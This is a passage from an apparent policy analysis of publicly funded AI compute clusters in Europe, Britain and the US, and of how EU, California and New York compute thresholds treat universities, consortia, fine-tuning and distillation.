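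National machines are rarely devoted to a single training run because they exist to serve many users. Apertus, its computing centre's flagship project, used at most 4,096 chips on Alps, while other work used the rest of the machine. A run on that many chips would take 102 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 2.8 years to reach 10^26. Giving a run all of Alps for 388 days would make every other user of that hardware wait more than a year. Isambard-AI has around 1,000 projects, and the British open access call caps each project at about 3% of the machine.

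Two public awards already come close to the EU threshold. OpenEuroLLM's grant would provide at most about 10^25 FLOP, spread over four machines and many experiments. EUROPA's prize could provide up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the consortium used nearly all of that for one model, the EU would have funded a model presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, and EUROPA would lose the open-source exemption from documentation requirements.

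### The planned clusters

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", and it has since described up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Partnerships of companies and public bodies would build and own them. Private investors are expected to pay most of the cost, and they will presumably use or sell most of the computing time. The EU would receive a share in return for its contribution. The gigafactories are still plans, so their final size and access terms could change.

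The US Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump started in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. The department is working with Nvidia and Oracle to develop Solstice, the largest machine it has announced for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, and a smaller machine, Equinox, is to have 10,000. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first round of 278 projects. The programme's consortium has over 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories.

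If those 278 projects shared a year of Solstice equally, each would get about 7.9 million H100-hours, or 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than the Apertus run took but below the EU threshold. The actual split will be far less even, and many of the projects may never use Solstice. Microsoft has also promised the programme $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. At October's price, the full amount would buy about 15 million H100-hours, enough to train one model with just over 10^25 FLOP.

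The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million for Britain's next large machine, a national AI supercomputer that will join the AIRR in 2030 and serve researchers, start-ups and public services. A separate £750 million machine at the University of Edinburgh is for national supercomputing more broadly. The government has not published a chip count for the AI machine, but £400 million of its budget is for chips, which would buy 18,000 H100-class chips at about $30,000 each. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.35-fold a year until 2030, the same money would buy around 60,000 H100 equivalents, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in a week and 10^26 in ten weeks.

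This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Of the £400 million, £150 million is for chips specialized for inference, which may be of little use for training. Those chips could run thousands of AI agents without bringing anyone closer to a legal threshold, because none of the thresholds count the compute a model uses to answer.

California may also build a public cluster, called CalCompute. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California, and to recommend how to choose its users. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

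### A few national teams or an open call

A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips could supply about 2.2 billion H100-hours a year. That is enough for 22 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for 22,000 small grants of 100,000 hours. The thresholds for the most capable models would apply to all 22 runs but to none of the small grants.

A national team with 100 million GPU-hours also poses a different danger, because it could build a general model well beyond the best open-weight ones if it had the methods and data. A run of that size is hard to hide, so the main risks would be theft, an accident or a decision to publish. All three depend on how carefully a few organizations behave.

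With 22,000 grants, N in the formula for marginal risk is far larger, and nobody could examine each recipient closely. An open call on a machine of this size therefore needs screening by subject, because the amount of compute indicates very little about a small project.

Vetting the team does not show that its project is safe. Burt lists faster weapons design, autonomous laboratories and early detection of biological threats among the Genesis Mission's challenges. A model could test its own biological protocols in such laboratories, so access to them may matter more than access to the chips.

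### Universities and public consortia under each law

The laws differ in how they treat a public body that trains a very large model.

New York has the clearest exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, or to the Empire AI Consortium and Institute. Empire AI is a computing centre shared by New York's research universities and partly funded by the state, so the act exempts a public compute scheme by name. The exemption makes little practical difference yet, because reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 11,400 H100-class chips, far more than Empire AI is known to have.

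Before the March amendment, the National Law Review described the university exemption as conditional. The exemption may not carry over if a university sells a model or hands it to a company.

California's SB 53 contains no academic exemption, and its revenue test may work against universities. A large university with tuition fees, research contracts and hospitals can easily take in more than $500 million a year, and it would then have every duty of a large company. However, SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains such a model and does not define "person", so a state university might argue that it is not one.

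A research consortium with little revenue, or a subsidized start-up, would have only the lighter duties. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so small ones face little enforcement apart from protections that let whistleblowers sue. Sharing a model with outside researchers mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a consortium could also share it with its partners without publishing a report.

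A revenue test makes some sense when developers pay for their own compute, because a company that can spend $274 million on a single run usually has large revenues or rich backers. Public compute weakens that connection, because a start-up with no sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP on a government cluster and still count as small under the test.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test, and its definition of a provider includes public authorities. The European Commission considers a consortium's coordinator to be the usual provider. The main exemption is Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Recital 25 adds that the rules should not otherwise affect research on a model before it reaches the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

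A consortium that publishes a model for businesses and public services to use could hardly claim that research was its sole purpose. The guidelines also list a first upload to a public download site as an example of placing a model on the market. A university might argue that publishing research is not a "commercial activity", which the legal definition requires even for free models, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that is right.

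The gap is bigger for models that stay inside the laboratory. If a university trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, used it only for research and never released it, the AI Act would probably not require the university to protect it from theft. A company that trained the same model for sale would have to notify the Commission before training finished. The university's model might be the more attractive target for theft, because nobody could download it legally.

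The Commission seems to have wanted most academic models out of scope. It raised the indicative threshold to 10^23 FLOP after a public consultation, and according to a footnote, the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits. But public consortia now train models above that threshold. Of the seven general models compared earlier, all except Fugaku-LLM took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

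A funder can close many of these gaps without new legislation. The agreement for a large grant can require the same tests, security and incident reports that the law would require of a company, and the funder can withdraw the compute if the team does not comply. This would also work in Britain, which has no legal compute threshold.

### What falls below every line

Fine-tuning almost never uses enough compute to reach the one-third threshold. For an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 million GPU-hours, which is more than the largest British award. The hostile training in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.04% of the original compute, some 800 times less than a third. Even the reinforcement learning run of a million attempts, the most plausible hazardous alteration that would need a grant, would use only 0.15% of the original compute.

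The rule is easier to trigger with smaller models. A third of TildeOpen's training compute is 120,000 GPU-hours, so a team with a large grant could exceed that amount. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

The US state laws do not cover most people who modify existing models either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 FLOP. Someone who downloads a model trained with that much compute and spends an hour removing its refusals has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

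The laws can exclude specialized models of any size. The Commission's examples include a chess program and a weather model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, that don't count as general-purpose because they do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences probably wouldn't count either. California's definition similarly requires broad training data and general output. Evo 2 was trained with 22 times as much compute as the revoked US order's threshold for biological models, so that order would have covered it, but none of the current laws clearly does.

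Even the revoked threshold would have missed many biological models. Training AlphaFold took at most a few percent of that much compute, and the largest protein model in the filtering experiments took about a seventeenth. A threshold low enough to include both would also cover many harmless biological models, so officials would need to look at the training data and what the model predicts.

Distillation leaves another gap in the thresholds. The Commission's method for the 10^25 threshold counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards, but not compute used to train the stronger model from which another is distilled. The distilled model can therefore be almost as capable as the stronger one and remain well below the threshold. National Law Review reports that the earlier version of New York's act explicitly covered distilled models, whereas Morrison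 Foerster describes a frontier model under the amended act only by its total compute.

### How many models cross without subsidy

Companies had passed the EU threshold dozens of times by mid-2025. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 others that it could not rule out as having reached that level. The 33 came from 12 companies, seven of them American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. None came from a university or a supercomputing centre. The Saudi company, Aramco, is mostly state-owned, and the list does not show whether any of the other companies received subsidies.

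In many cases, developers disclosed too little to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from test scores. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed just above the threshold could easily belong below it. The search also covered biology and game-playing and found nothing public at that scale.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how spending, hardware and the number of models would grow. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

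| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These figures include only notable models that involve a new training run, so they leave out later versions of the same model. They also depend on developers announcing what they train, and companies now reveal so little that outsiders may struggle to check whether there really are 30.

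If five gigafactories and Solstice each produced one model above 10^26 FLOP every year, they would add six models a year to an average of about 68 in the median scenario from 2027 to 2030, an increase of about 9%. The number of developers with such models could grow by a much larger percentage, because most of the 68 would probably come from companies that had already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Each of the six new developers would be another place from which someone could steal a frontier-scale model.

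### Thresholds as a first filter

The case for thresholds is mostly practical. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, long before anyone can test the model. With a single numerical threshold, thousands of small developers also don't have to prove that their models are harmless. The Commission chose compute for such reasons, while conceding that it is an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

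Public machines are a particularly good place to apply a threshold, because the operator already has most of the data. The Commission's hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L how long they run, H their peak speed and U the proportion of that peak the run achieves. The operator can read N and L from its job records and knows H. Only U has to come from the team, and setting it to 100% gives an upper limit. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, no project with less than 2.8 million GPU-hours can reach 10^25. That clears every British award without a single question to the applicant.

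Whether a model crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold is less certain when its reported training compute is close to that figure. Developers' estimates may be off by 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.04 × 10^25.

The stronger objection is that compute tracks danger poorly even among general models. Several recent open-weight models took 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and about a twentieth of the US one, although the best open models trail the frontier by only months. Inflection-2, from 2023, is far weaker than these models, but Epoch AI lists it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, took about 10^26 FLOP by outside estimates, so it's unclear whether it crossed the US threshold. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse each year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes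 10^25 FLOP today will be within reach of a small compute grant in a little over four years.

The EU partly answers this objection by letting the Commission designate a dangerous model that is below the compute threshold. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and by then an open-weight model may be on thousands of computers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future. It left them out of the law for now and told the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

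Updates could raise or lower the thresholds. Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to raise them or cope with hundreds of models. Raising them would keep the workload manageable and the rules focused on the largest developers, but it would also put the thresholds even further above open-weight models, specialized biology models and anything that a research grant can pay for.
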